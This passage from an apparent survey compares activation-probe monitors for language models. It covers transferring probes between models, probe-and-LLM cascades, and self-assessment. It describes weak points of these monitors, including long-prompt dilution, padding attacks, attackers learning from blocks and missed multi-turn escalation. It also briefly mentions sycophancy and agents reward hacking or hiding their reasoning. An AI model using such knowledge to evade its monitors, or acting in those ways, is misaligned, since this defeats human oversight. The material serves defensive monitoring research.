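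Suppose model B's activation space is model A's rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. A probe with weights (1, 0) on A then becomes (0, 1) on B. If a harmful request produces the activations (0.9, −0.2) in A, the original probe scores it 0.9. The same request produces (0.2, 0.9) in B, where the rotated probe also scores it 0.9 but the original probe scores it 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the original probe would miss the request in B.

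If the two models have activation vectors of different lengths, R is a rectangular matrix that fits the smaller space inside the larger one without changing the distances between points. After the engineer subtracts the average, the activations from 600 sentences span at most 599 dimensions, and the translation drops any part of the probe that lies outside them.

The engineer computes the rotated weights once, in advance, so the monitor costs no more to run than any other linear probe.

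### Measuring angles to shared examples

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, introduced a method that needs no map between the models. The engineer picks a fixed list of examples, called anchors, and describes every input by how close it is to each of them. Bakker and Louizos use the angle between activation vectors:

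r_j(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(a_j) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a_j)‖) )

Here a_j is the j-th anchor, and g(x) joins the activations from all the model's layers into one vector. Using 300 anchors gives 300 numbers for each input, whatever the model's width or depth. The engineer trains a probe on those numbers for one model and applies it unchanged to another model.

If the anchors in the two-dimensional example are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in A, the request at (0.9, −0.2) makes angles of 12.5 and 102.5 degrees with them. In B the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the request at (0.2, 0.9) makes the same two angles. The probe doesn't need to change, because the rotation doesn't affect the angles used to describe the request.

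Bakker and Louizos tested probe transfer on three monitoring tasks. One probe read the model's activations just before it answered a multiple-choice question and predicted which option was correct. Another predicted whether a safety classifier would call the model's reply unsafe. A third used the first 128 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem to predict whether the final answer would be right. They transferred whichever old model's probe worked best on the other models for which they had labels.

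| Task | New model's own ordinary probe | New model's own probe on angles | Transferred probe on angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU (two options) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (two options) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

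These are AUROCs. Researchers usually report the share of above-chance performance that a probe keeps:

share kept = (AUROC of transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of own probe − 0.5)

For BeaverTails this is 0.364 / 0.449, or 81%. Averaged within each kind of monitoring, the transferred probes kept at least 85%.

The mathematics result is the most surprising, because the label depends on what each model goes on to write. But it fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that a model's own activations give no advantage in predicting its mistakes in mathematics.

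Some transfers failed completely, which the averages do not show. On TruthfulQA, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B performed close to chance, although that model's own probe worked well. On MATH-500, probes transferred to GPT-OSS-20B had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.53, compared with almost 0.79 for probes trained on it. GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, which may be part of the reason, but Bakker and Louizos could not separate this from the model's other differences. In both cases, the activations contained the information, but the transferred probe did not read it correctly. An operator without labels for the new model would have had no obvious warning of either failure.

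A difference in size seems to be less of an obstacle. On MMLU, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.948 when applied to one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model itself. A probe trained on the larger model performed near chance on the smaller one, but the smaller model's own probe reached only 0.682.

### What survives the rotation

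Alpman and Altun tested rotation on six models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo), which gives 30 ordered pairs of an old and a new model. They computed each rotation from 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and read activations at the last token of the prompt, at a layer 60% of the way through each model. The AUROCs below are for difference-of-means probes on the first 12 pairs they tested, before they added the other 18. All figures are medians, so the percentages don't follow exactly from the AUROCs.

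| What the probe separates | New model's own probe | Rotated probe | Share kept, first 12 pairs | Share kept, later 18 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe requests and safe ones with alarming words (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard and easy mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
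| True and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

For the three properties of the input, the rotated probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance performance without using any labels from the new model. On TruthfulQA, the rotated probe kept only 74% when measured against a logistic probe trained on the new model. The figure is higher against a difference-of-means probe, which performs worse there.

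A rotated probe can work even when it points in a very different direction from the native one. On MATH-500, the cosine between them was only about 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Several directions in a model's activations can evidently carry much the same information about difficulty.

Alpman and Altun also tested Bakker and Louizos's method, relative representations, on all 30 pairs. Across the four tasks, its median AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.878 for rotation. With thresholds that flagged 5% of XSTest's safe requests, the rotated difference-of-means probe caught 81% of the unsafe ones, close to the 86% that a native probe caught. The relative method caught 6% with a logistic probe and 41% with a difference-of-means probe. It also had to store about 148 megabytes of anchor activations and read every layer, while the rotated probe took up 7 kilobytes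 and read one layer.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to relative representations, because Alpman and Altun used the neutral SQuAD sentences as anchors, whereas Bakker and Louizos take theirs from each task's training data. An input about explosives is probably easier to place by its distance from other dangerous requests than from encyclopedia sentences. But an operator who no longer has the original data often has only neutral sentences to use, and in that case rotation looks like the better choice.

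### Sycophancy

Rotation worked much worse when the label depended on the model's behaviour. Alpman and Altun labelled a prompt positive for sycophancy if the model changed its answer to match the user's opinion. The AUROC of logistic probes fell from 0.82 on their own model to 0.62 on another, and that of difference-of-means probes from 0.78 to 0.71.

Part of the loss came from the translation, and part came from the models giving in to the user on different prompts. When the user's opinion went against both models' usual answers, they behaved the same way only 70% of the time. On those prompts, disagreement between the labels explained 98% of the loss for difference-of-means probes. Over all 300 test prompts, this disagreement explained only 31%, and the rest came from the probe pointing in a worse direction.

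A better map could correct the probe's direction, but the two models would still give in on different prompts. The test covered only 32 claims and four models, so the exact split is uncertain. Alpman and Altun conclude that, for sycophancy, an operator still needs labels from the new model.

### Comparison with text classifiers

A text classifier needs no translation between models, so a transferred probe is worth using only if it outperforms one. Alpman and Altun trained two small text classifiers. One counts words and gives rare words more weight. The other uses MiniLM, a compact language model that turns text into a vector.

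| Test | Word counts | MiniLM | Rotated probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, same source as the training data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Prompt injection, different source | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Harmful requests, JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Unsafe requests, XSTest | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The text classifiers did as well as the probe on familiar phrasing but worse when the wording changed. On 100 harmless prompts that contained suspicious words, such as questions about computer security, the word counter raised false alarms on 22%, MiniLM on 43%, and the rotated probe on none. Padding attacks with 100 harmless words lowered MiniLM's recall by 84 percentage points and the probe's by 3.

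However, MiniLM and a word counter are weak baselines. A large language model that reads the prompt would probably not misclassify it because of a security lecture or some padding. These results show that a translated probe can beat text monitors that use a similar amount of compute, but they don't show how it compares with stronger monitors.

Alpman and Altun hid malicious instructions in 300 documents of about 4,000 tokens and applied probes trained on short prompts. On these long documents, a word counter now did better than the rotated probes, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.72 to 0.76. Native probes trained on short prompts reached only 0.77, so translation was not the main problem. The researchers don't know why the probes did badly. An operator whose agents read long web pages should test a probe on documents of that length before working out how to transfer it to another model.

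### Why a cruder probe travels better

Difference-of-means probes, the simpler kind, transferred as well as or better than logistic probes on all four of Alpman and Altun's main tasks.

Logistic probes put more weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary within a class, and those directions match worst between models. Alpman and Altun measured how well each direction of variation in one model lined up with its rotated counterpart in another. Directions with more variation lined up better in all 120 combinations of task and model pair.

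The researchers could also change the probe gradually from one kind to the other. On TruthfulQA, the last step towards a pure difference of means lowered the AUROC on the probe's own model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it on other models from 0.81 to 0.82. An engineer who tunes a probe on the old model in the usual way will therefore tend to pick a version that transfers less well to other models.

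More training data can make a probe work less well on another model. For a probe that relied heavily on the low-variation directions, increasing the training set from 30 to 300 TruthfulQA examples raised the AUROC on the old model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it on the new one from 0.72 to 0.62. The probe was learning details specific to the old model.

### Rotation or regression

Lee and Kondor instead translate probes with ridge regression, which seems to conflict with the success of rotation. Ridge regression fits a matrix M that predicts A's activations from B's, with a penalty λ on large weights. M can stretch and shrink the space as well as turn it.

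With such a map, the probe has to travel by the reverse route. The monitor could convert each new activation vector h_B into A's coordinates and apply the old probe there, and

w_A · (M h_B) = (Mᵀ w_A) · h_B

so the translated weights are Mᵀ w_A, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain. If B doubles one of A's activations, a weight of 1 on it should become 0.5. Sending the probe through the forward map would wrongly turn it into 2. For a rotation between spaces of equal size, both routes give the same answer. With ridge maps fitted on neutral text, Sadeghi and Becker kept 81% to 91% of above-chance performance across three model families, for probes that detected truthfulness and sentiment.

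Lee and Kondor work with a bank of several probes. They stack the probes' weight vectors into a matrix and discard every direction that all of them ignore, because movement along it cannot change any score. They call what remains the probe-visible quotient, and ridge regression then only has to match that part of the two spaces. With 11 probes trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, they got the following AUROCs on Mistral-7B without using any of its labels:

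| Concept | Probe on Qwen-2.5-7B | Translated to Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 |

The loss on jailbreaking is serious for a safety monitor, and Lee and Kondor themselves don't regard every translated probe as ready to deploy.

Their main comparisons are between ridge regression and ordinary least squares, principal components and a random projection, so they don't show whether a rotation would have done better. Alpman and Altun compared ridge regression with rotation on all 30 pairs. Ridge regression predicted activations on neutral sentences more accurately, but its translated probes had an AUROC of 0.846 across the four tasks, against 0.878 for rotation. Using 20,000 sentences instead of 600 narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Three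 kinds of nonlinear map also fitted the sentences better than rotation did but transferred worse.

A better fit can hurt because the penalty treats directions unequally. Along each direction of B's activations, ridge regression keeps a share

s² / (s² + λ)

of the signal, where s² measures how much the neutral sentences vary in that direction. With λ = 10, a direction with s² = 100 keeps 91% of its signal and one with s² = 1 keeps 9%. The loss hardly affects predictions on neutral text, because that text rarely moves in the second direction. A probe may still depend on it. In Alpman and Altun's data, the quarter of directions with the most variation held 97% of the variation in neutral text, but 40% of the squared weight of the MATH-500 probes lay elsewhere. A rotation preserves all the directions it covers equally.

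Much of the disagreement disappears if the sentences resemble the traffic. Alpman and Altun also used ridge regression to predict the old probe's scores directly, which is close to Lee and Kondor's approach. This method had an AUROC of 0.850 with neutral sentences and 0.903 with unlabelled text similar to each task, practically the same as rotation's 0.902. An operator with only neutral text should prefer rotation, and one with relevant unlabelled text can use either.

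The quotient is also meant to warn an engineer about concepts the bank doesn't cover. Lee and Kondor measure how much of a new probe's direction lies within the span of the bank. For a probe that detects privacy violations, the share was only 0.014. Its AUROC on Mistral was 0.68 through the quotient and 0.93 through a map of the full activations. They count such cases against the full map because it gives no sign that the transfer can be trusted. But the full map worked here, and the warning would have led the operator to reject a good monitor. The warning may still be useful for a bank with many varied probes, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of accuracy.

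### Better sentences, more sources and the choice of layer

An operator can improve a rotation without labels by using more varied text. In Alpman and Altun's tests, replacing the SQuAD sentences with the same number of sentences from a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and text in ten languages raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89 for prompt injections from a new source. It made little difference on the four main tasks.

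Averaging the rotated probes from several old models also helps, because their errors partly cancel. On TruthfulQA, averaging raised the AUROC by about 0.02 and closed 44% of the gap to a native probe.

Translating a probe from model A to model B and then from B to C usually lost little performance compared with translating it directly from A to C. The worst chain, however, kept only 47% of the direct translation's above-chance performance. After a second upgrade, it is safer to translate directly from the original model.

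The choice of layer can matter more than any of this. When Alpman and Altun read the models at the layer halfway through instead of 60% of the way through, the rotated TruthfulQA probes' scores on the first 12 pairs dropped from 0.82 to 0.67, while native probes' scores dropped only from 0.87 to 0.81.

Matching layers by relative depth is a simplification. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to learn which layers correspond. Each layer of one model matched a band of neighbouring layers in the other, and the learned map beat fixed pairings in every group of models. Even so, probes that detected hallucinations on trivia questions had average AUROCs of only 0.66 to 0.69 after transfer, across 42 pairs of models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters.

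### Reusing a probe on a model's successors

If the new model descends from the old one, an operator may not need to translate the probe. Developers often fine-tune a base model into a chat model, or into a reasoning model by training it on a stronger model's solutions (a form of distillation). The new model starts with the base model's weights, so its activations should still represent roughly the same things.

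Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then ran each probe unchanged on a version of its model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and on the developer's own chat version. On XSTest, the AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the other versions. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of requests, they changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

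This happened even though the direction from safe to unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. A turn of that size costs less than it seems to. If the scores of safe and unsafe requests follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, and d is the distance between their means in units of that spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution. If the two groups also form round clouds of equal size in the activation space, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of d. At 30 degrees this is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to 0.90. The probes on the distilled models kept even more, between 88% and 98%. Part of the turn was probably in directions that the probes ignore.

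False alarms rose on the distilled models even though the AUROCs stayed stable, so checking only the AUROC would have missed the change. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but are benign when run on the base models, and 38% to 68% when run on the distilled models.

Tsatsos also found that the probes were partly detecting alarming language. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, but by as little as 0.03 on OR-Bench.

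### Sharing the rules

GAVEL, a framework for monitoring activations with rules, lets teams share the rules instead of translating probes between models. Its detectors look for fairly specific concepts in the activations, such as making a threat or processing a payment, and a safety team writes logical rules that combine those concepts. For example, a rule for extortion might require a threat and a demand for payment in the same conversation. Because the rule refers to concepts by name, another team can use it on a different model, much as security companies exchange rules for recognising malware.

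The detectors behind the rules are still fitted to one model, so an engineer has to retrain them on the example texts and reset their thresholds for each new model. The rules and texts can be reused, so the work is mostly computation. This only works if someone kept the texts, and in that case an ordinary probe would be easy to retrain too.

The same rule can also perform differently on different models, because it inherits the errors of the detectors it combines. If a rule requires two concepts, and each detector finds its concept 90% of the time independently of the other, the rule catches 81% of cases. If each detector's recall falls to 70% on a new model, the rule catches 49%.

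### What translation still requires

Rotating a probe to fit a new model requires activations from both the old and new models on the same sentences. A company that rents a closed model cannot get these activations, and even the developer has to record the old model's activations before retiring it. It would be sensible to store them with each probe, using a varied set of sentences. Relative representations are more convenient because an engineer who can run the new model needs only the old probe and the anchor texts.

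The operator also has to set the threshold again on the new model's traffic. When Alpman and Altun chose a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts from one dataset, rotated probes flagged 31% of the safe requests in XSTest. Native probes flagged 27%, so most of the error came from the change of dataset. Setting the threshold on 125 safe requests from XSTest brought the typical rate back to 5%, but the rate was above 10% in about one trial in twenty.

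Most of this evidence comes from small models. Alpman and Altun used models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Bakker and Louizos tested transfer at 70 billion parameters, but only on one task and within one model family. None of these experiments shows how well a probe would transfer between the much larger models that leading developers deploy.

Alpman and Altun advise operators to retrain the probe on the new model whenever they still have the labelled texts, because retraining takes few resources and usually works better. The advice may apply even to operators who no longer have those texts. A rotated probe was only as good as a native probe trained on four or fewer labelled examples for XSTest, 19 for hh-rlhf, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for MATH-500. An operator who wants to rule out a failure like the one on GPT-OSS needs labelled examples from the new model anyway, and a few dozen may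 be enough to train a replacement.

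## Which monitors detect more, and at what cost, on language models

Refitting a probe for every model release is worthwhile only if the probe detects more than a text monitor, or nearly as much for far less money. Several developers published direct comparisons of the two in 2026, most of them on requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they can look much like requests for help defending a computer system.

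### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect harmful cybersecurity prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with prompted monitors built on three Gemini models. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short single messages. All nine test sets differed from the training data in some way, and two contained very long prompts that placed harmful or harmless requests alongside whole code repositories. The harmless prompts in those two sets averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

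A plain average over a long prompt dilutes a brief signal, so an attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. It first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, which produces a vector y_j. One learned vector, q, determines the token's weight and another, v, determines its value. The score is the weighted average

score = Σ_j exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

The full probe adds up several such scores, each with its own q and v.

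Attention pooling helps, but it still fails on long enough prompts. Suppose one harmful token has q·y = 5 and a value of 10, and both numbers are 0 for every other token. The harmful token's weight is e⁵, or about 148, and every other token's weight is 1. The score is 1.29 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but 0.0015 in a prompt of a million.

Kramár and colleagues therefore compute the weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest result:

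score = max_t ( Σ_{j=t−9..t} α_j v_j / Σ_{j=t−9..t} α_j )

where α_j = exp(q·y_j) and v_j = v·y_j. In the example, the score is now 9.4 however long the prompt is.

Taking the maximum score across tokens can cause false alarms on long prompts, because a high score is more likely to occur by chance when there are more tokens. One probe, which used the highest-scoring single token for each of 20 attention heads, caught every long attack in testing but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

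The table shows the main results. The weighted test error combines the miss rates and false-positive rates from all nine collections.

| Monitor | Weighted test error | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
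| Rolling-window probe, scored by highest token | 2.50% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Rolling-window probe (the selected design) | 2.64% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Linear probe on average activations | 6.18% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |

The linear probe did fairly well on short attacks but missed almost every long one. The rolling window fixed most of this problem without any long training examples.

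In Kramár and colleagues' table, Flash and Pro both have lower test errors than every probe, while the best probes beat Flash-Lite. These results contradict their statement that the rolling-window probe scored by its highest token outperforms all the language models.

The order also depends on the weight given to each kind of error. The paper gives weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, but the totals in the table match weights of 50, 2 and 2. With the stated weights, Flash would still come first at about 3.1%, but the highest-token probe would come second at 3.6%, ahead of Pro at 4.1%. The error bars are also wide, so the safest conclusion is that the best probes came close to the larger Gemini models.

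The probes were weaker on conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious over several messages. The selected probe missed 26% of these attacks and Flash missed 14%. The training data included only 41 such attacks, which may explain part of the gap.

Training on long prompts also works, as the third row shows, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Storage is the main difficulty. If each token has 5,000 two-byte activations, a million-token prompt takes up 10 gigabytes.

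The choice of probe design affected test error much more than the random starting point used in training. Across 100 training runs per design, each from a different starting point, the median test error was 2.5% for the best design and 6.4% for the linear probe. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found one with an error of 2.53%, no better than the best hand-made probe. On public datasets whose test examples resembled the training examples, an ordinary attention probe was already among the best, so more complex designs seem to help mainly when inputs differ in length from the training examples.

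### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

The probes' main advantage is price. Kramár and colleagues put their cost at less than a ten-thousandth of a prompted language model's. An operator can therefore run a probe on every request and pay for a language model only when the probe is unsure. This arrangement is a cascade, and its rule uses two thresholds:

- if p ≤ τ₁, treat the request as harmless
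- if τ₁ < p < τ₂, ask the language model
- if p ≥ τ₂, treat the request as harmful

With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.95, for example, a request that scores 0.03 goes straight through, one that scores 0.5 goes to the language model, and one that scores 0.98 triggers an alarm immediately.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers first send every validation prompt to the language model. They then hand prompts to the probe from the two ends of its score range, at each step choosing the end that adds less error per call saved. The two ends don't affect each other, so a computer can find the best pair of thresholds quickly.

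A cascade that ran a probe first and sent about 8% of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than either monitor alone. A cascade could also beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost. Combining the two helps because they make different mistakes. For example, the selected probe missed half as many long attacks as Flash, but Flash did better on conversations that escalate. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars are wide, but the cost saving is large enough to be clear.

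A cascade can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. If an attack scores below τ₁, the language model never sees it.

In Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues similarly put a linear probe first and follow it with a combination of a probe and a separate text classifier. This system added less than a fortieth as much computation as their earlier text classifier, which read prompts and replies together, and about an eighth as much as a two-stage system without probes. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both deployed cascades that begin with a probe.

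### Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe

The Gemini probes monitor only what users send. The Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano and colleagues developed at Reflection AI, also monitors what an AI agent does in response. It reads one layer of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters that uses about 23 billion of them for each token. The probe has about 350,000 parameters.

At each token, the probe reduces 5,120 activations to 64 features and uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers. The memory is a minGRU, a simple kind of recurrent network:

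m_t = (1 − g_t) ⊙ m_{t−1} + g_t ⊙ c_t

Here m_t is the memory after token t, c_t is the new content, g_t controls how much of the memory to replace, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The probe computes c_t and g_t from the current token's features. Where an entry of g_t is 0, the memory keeps its old value, and where it is 1, the new content replaces it. The score is a weighted sum of the memory, so it can depend on something the user wrote much earlier.

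Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on 52,387 conversations containing more than a million labelled chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. A language model divided the conversations into chunks and labelled them by answering a series of policy questions, using several calls per chunk. It left a chunk unlabelled if it was uncertain about an answer that could change the label.

The probe was compared with three prompted text monitors, including one built on Kimi K3. Each monitor's thresholds were set to flag at most 5% or 1% of harmless conversations in a validation set, then applied to new conversations.

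| Result on test conversations | Iris, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Iris, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful conversations detected | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Iris leads Kimi K3 by 93.1% to 72.7% in the headline comparison, but it also flagged more harmless chunks. Its lead is smaller, but still present, on a version of AUROC that counts only false-positive rates up to 10% and is scaled so that 0.5 still means random guessing and 1 is perfect. On chunks, Iris scored 0.884 on this measure and Kimi K3 scored 0.781.

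How much this matters depends on what the operator does with an alarm. An operator who reviews whole conversations afterwards would get almost the same recall from either monitor at the 5% setting, though Iris was well ahead at the 1% setting. An operator who wants to stop an agent during a harmful action needs to know where the harm occurs, and Iris was clearly better at locating it.

Most of Iris's false alarms on chunks came from conversations that also contained harm. It flagged 21% of the chunks labeled harmless in those conversations, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless ones. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks, many seemed harmful, so part of the false-positive rate may reflect labeling mistakes.

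Text monitors did better than Iris on isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare. Alfano and colleagues tested the monitors on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless cybersecurity questions from a public benchmark. At the 1% setting, Iris detected 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 15 of the harmless questions (2.0%). A text monitor built on GLM-5.3 Flash detected 62.2% and flagged 2 (0.27%). These false-alarm rates are imprecise because so few questions were flagged, but all three text monitors had higher partial AUROCs than Iris on this benchmark.

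They also raised fewer false alarms on everyday coding sessions. At the 5% setting, none of the three flagged more than 0.09% of sessions, compared with 0.56% for Iris. However, the text monitors scored each session as a whole, while Iris scored every token and so had many more chances to raise an alarm.

### Training or internal access

Iris learned from about a million labels, while Kimi K3 received only instructions. The test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels, so the probe could also learn how that procedure labels borderline cases. The comparison shows that a specialised probe can beat a prompted general-purpose model, but not that the activations contained anything Kimi K3 could not have learned from the text.

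In another experiment, Alfano and colleagues tested how much the labels matter by training two probes with the same design on the same activations. One had a label for each chunk, and the other had a single label for each conversation. On harmful requests, the partial AUROC was 0.900 with chunk labels and 0.641 with conversation labels. Kimi K3, the text monitor, scored 0.849 without any training. The probe trained on conversation labels was therefore much worse than Kimi K3 at locating harm, even though it had full access to the activations. It was slightly better than the chunk-label probe at recognising harmful conversations as a whole.

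The Gemini comparison has the same imbalance, since the probes had training examples and the language models had only a prompt. The larger language models still outperformed the probes. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts without significant improvement, but they didn't fine-tune a text monitor on the probes' training data.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a standalone text classifier with 2% as many parameters as the monitored model. Retraining a copy of the model's final layer as a detector worked better than a standalone classifier a quarter of the model's size. A linear probe therefore performs about as well as a small text classifier and adds almost no computation, but a larger classifier may still detect more.

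The tests in Constitutional Classifiers++ support the same conclusion. Probes performed as well as small fine-tuned text classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks, and combining the two worked better than either alone. The probes evidently detected some attacks that those classifiers missed, though a larger text classifier might have detected them too.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, separated the effect of training from the effect of access to the model's internals. They asked models two-choice questions with and without an outside influence, which was a user's hint about a moral judgement in one task and an instruction hidden in a proposed code change in the other. The monitor had to predict whether the influence had changed the model's answer.

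The four monitors had the same design and predicted the same labels. Each was a small set of extra weights that switched on only after the conversation had ended, and could read but not alter the internal states the model had stored during it. One monitor learned from the states of the original conversation. The other three each learned from states that the same model produced while reading a different copy of the conversation. The first copy paraphrased the user's message, the second put the original text into a single message, and the third added a notice that the conversation was a replay.

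These are the AUROCs on four models:

| What the monitor had | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Training, paraphrased copy | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Training, same text in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Training, same text with replay notice | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Training, original states | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
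| Gap between the two answers' logits | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The monitor that read the text in one message is effectively a text monitor built on the same model. Training it raised the AUROC by 0.16 to 0.31 over the untrained monitor. In all the experiments, the original states added at most 0.014 to the AUROC of the best of the three copies. The gap between the logits, which requires no access to internal layers, performed nearly as well alone as the trained monitors. A model that only narrowly prefers the hinted answer has probably been influenced by the hint.

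The original states helped more when a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour. In those cases, prompts with nearly the same meaning led to different outcomes, so it was hard to tell from the wording alone what the model had done. This fits the distinction between labels that describe the input and labels that depend on the model. For harmful requests, where the label hardly depends on the model, the advantage of the original states might be smaller still.

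These experiments used single-token answers with written reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect may differ for a long agent task. The results also don't count against probes on compute, because the monitors that read a copy had to run the whole model a second time, which an ordinary probe doesn't need to do.

### Letting the model assess itself

An operator can also add a question about the monitoring task to the text and have the probe read the resulting activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025) call this prompted probing in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They recommend it when compute is available, because it needs less training data than ordinary probing and generalises well. When compute is scarce, they found it better to first convert the activations into sparse features with a separate network than to probe the activations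 directly.

In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic add a short instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

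Self-assessment takes much less compute than sending the conversation to another model. While a language model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Self-assessment reuses this cache, so the model only has to process the assessment instruction and a short answer, whereas a separate text monitor has to process the entire conversation from the beginning.

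On Claude Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another text monitor, so they would not fall if the stronger classifier missed a kind of misuse altogether.

*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that self-assessment added less than 2% to the computation on real traffic and took about ten output tokens. Across four model sizes, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. A small model may therefore judge its own conversations poorly, and an operator running one would probably do better with a larger text monitor.

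According to 凤凰网, Claude first learned to imitate example assessments written by Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it for accurate assessments. When Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud out of the training, recall on those categories barely fell. This is an advantage over probes, which need examples of each harm.

Self-assessment was less useful for blocking replies as they happened. It reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can learn from an immediate block which wording to change. Anthropic instead runs it in the background and looks for accounts with repeated flags.

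Grouping flags by account makes a false-positive rate of 1% much easier to manage. If an account has 20 harmless conversations a day and the errors are independent, the chance of three or more false flags that day is about one in a thousand. An account with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly get at least three flags. Real errors are less independent, since a security researcher might trigger the same false alarm every day. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

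### Reward hacking and misbehaving agents

The comparisons so far mostly concern users with harmful aims. Developers also want to detect agents that cheat on their tasks, but an agent's written reasoning may omit or disguise what it is doing.

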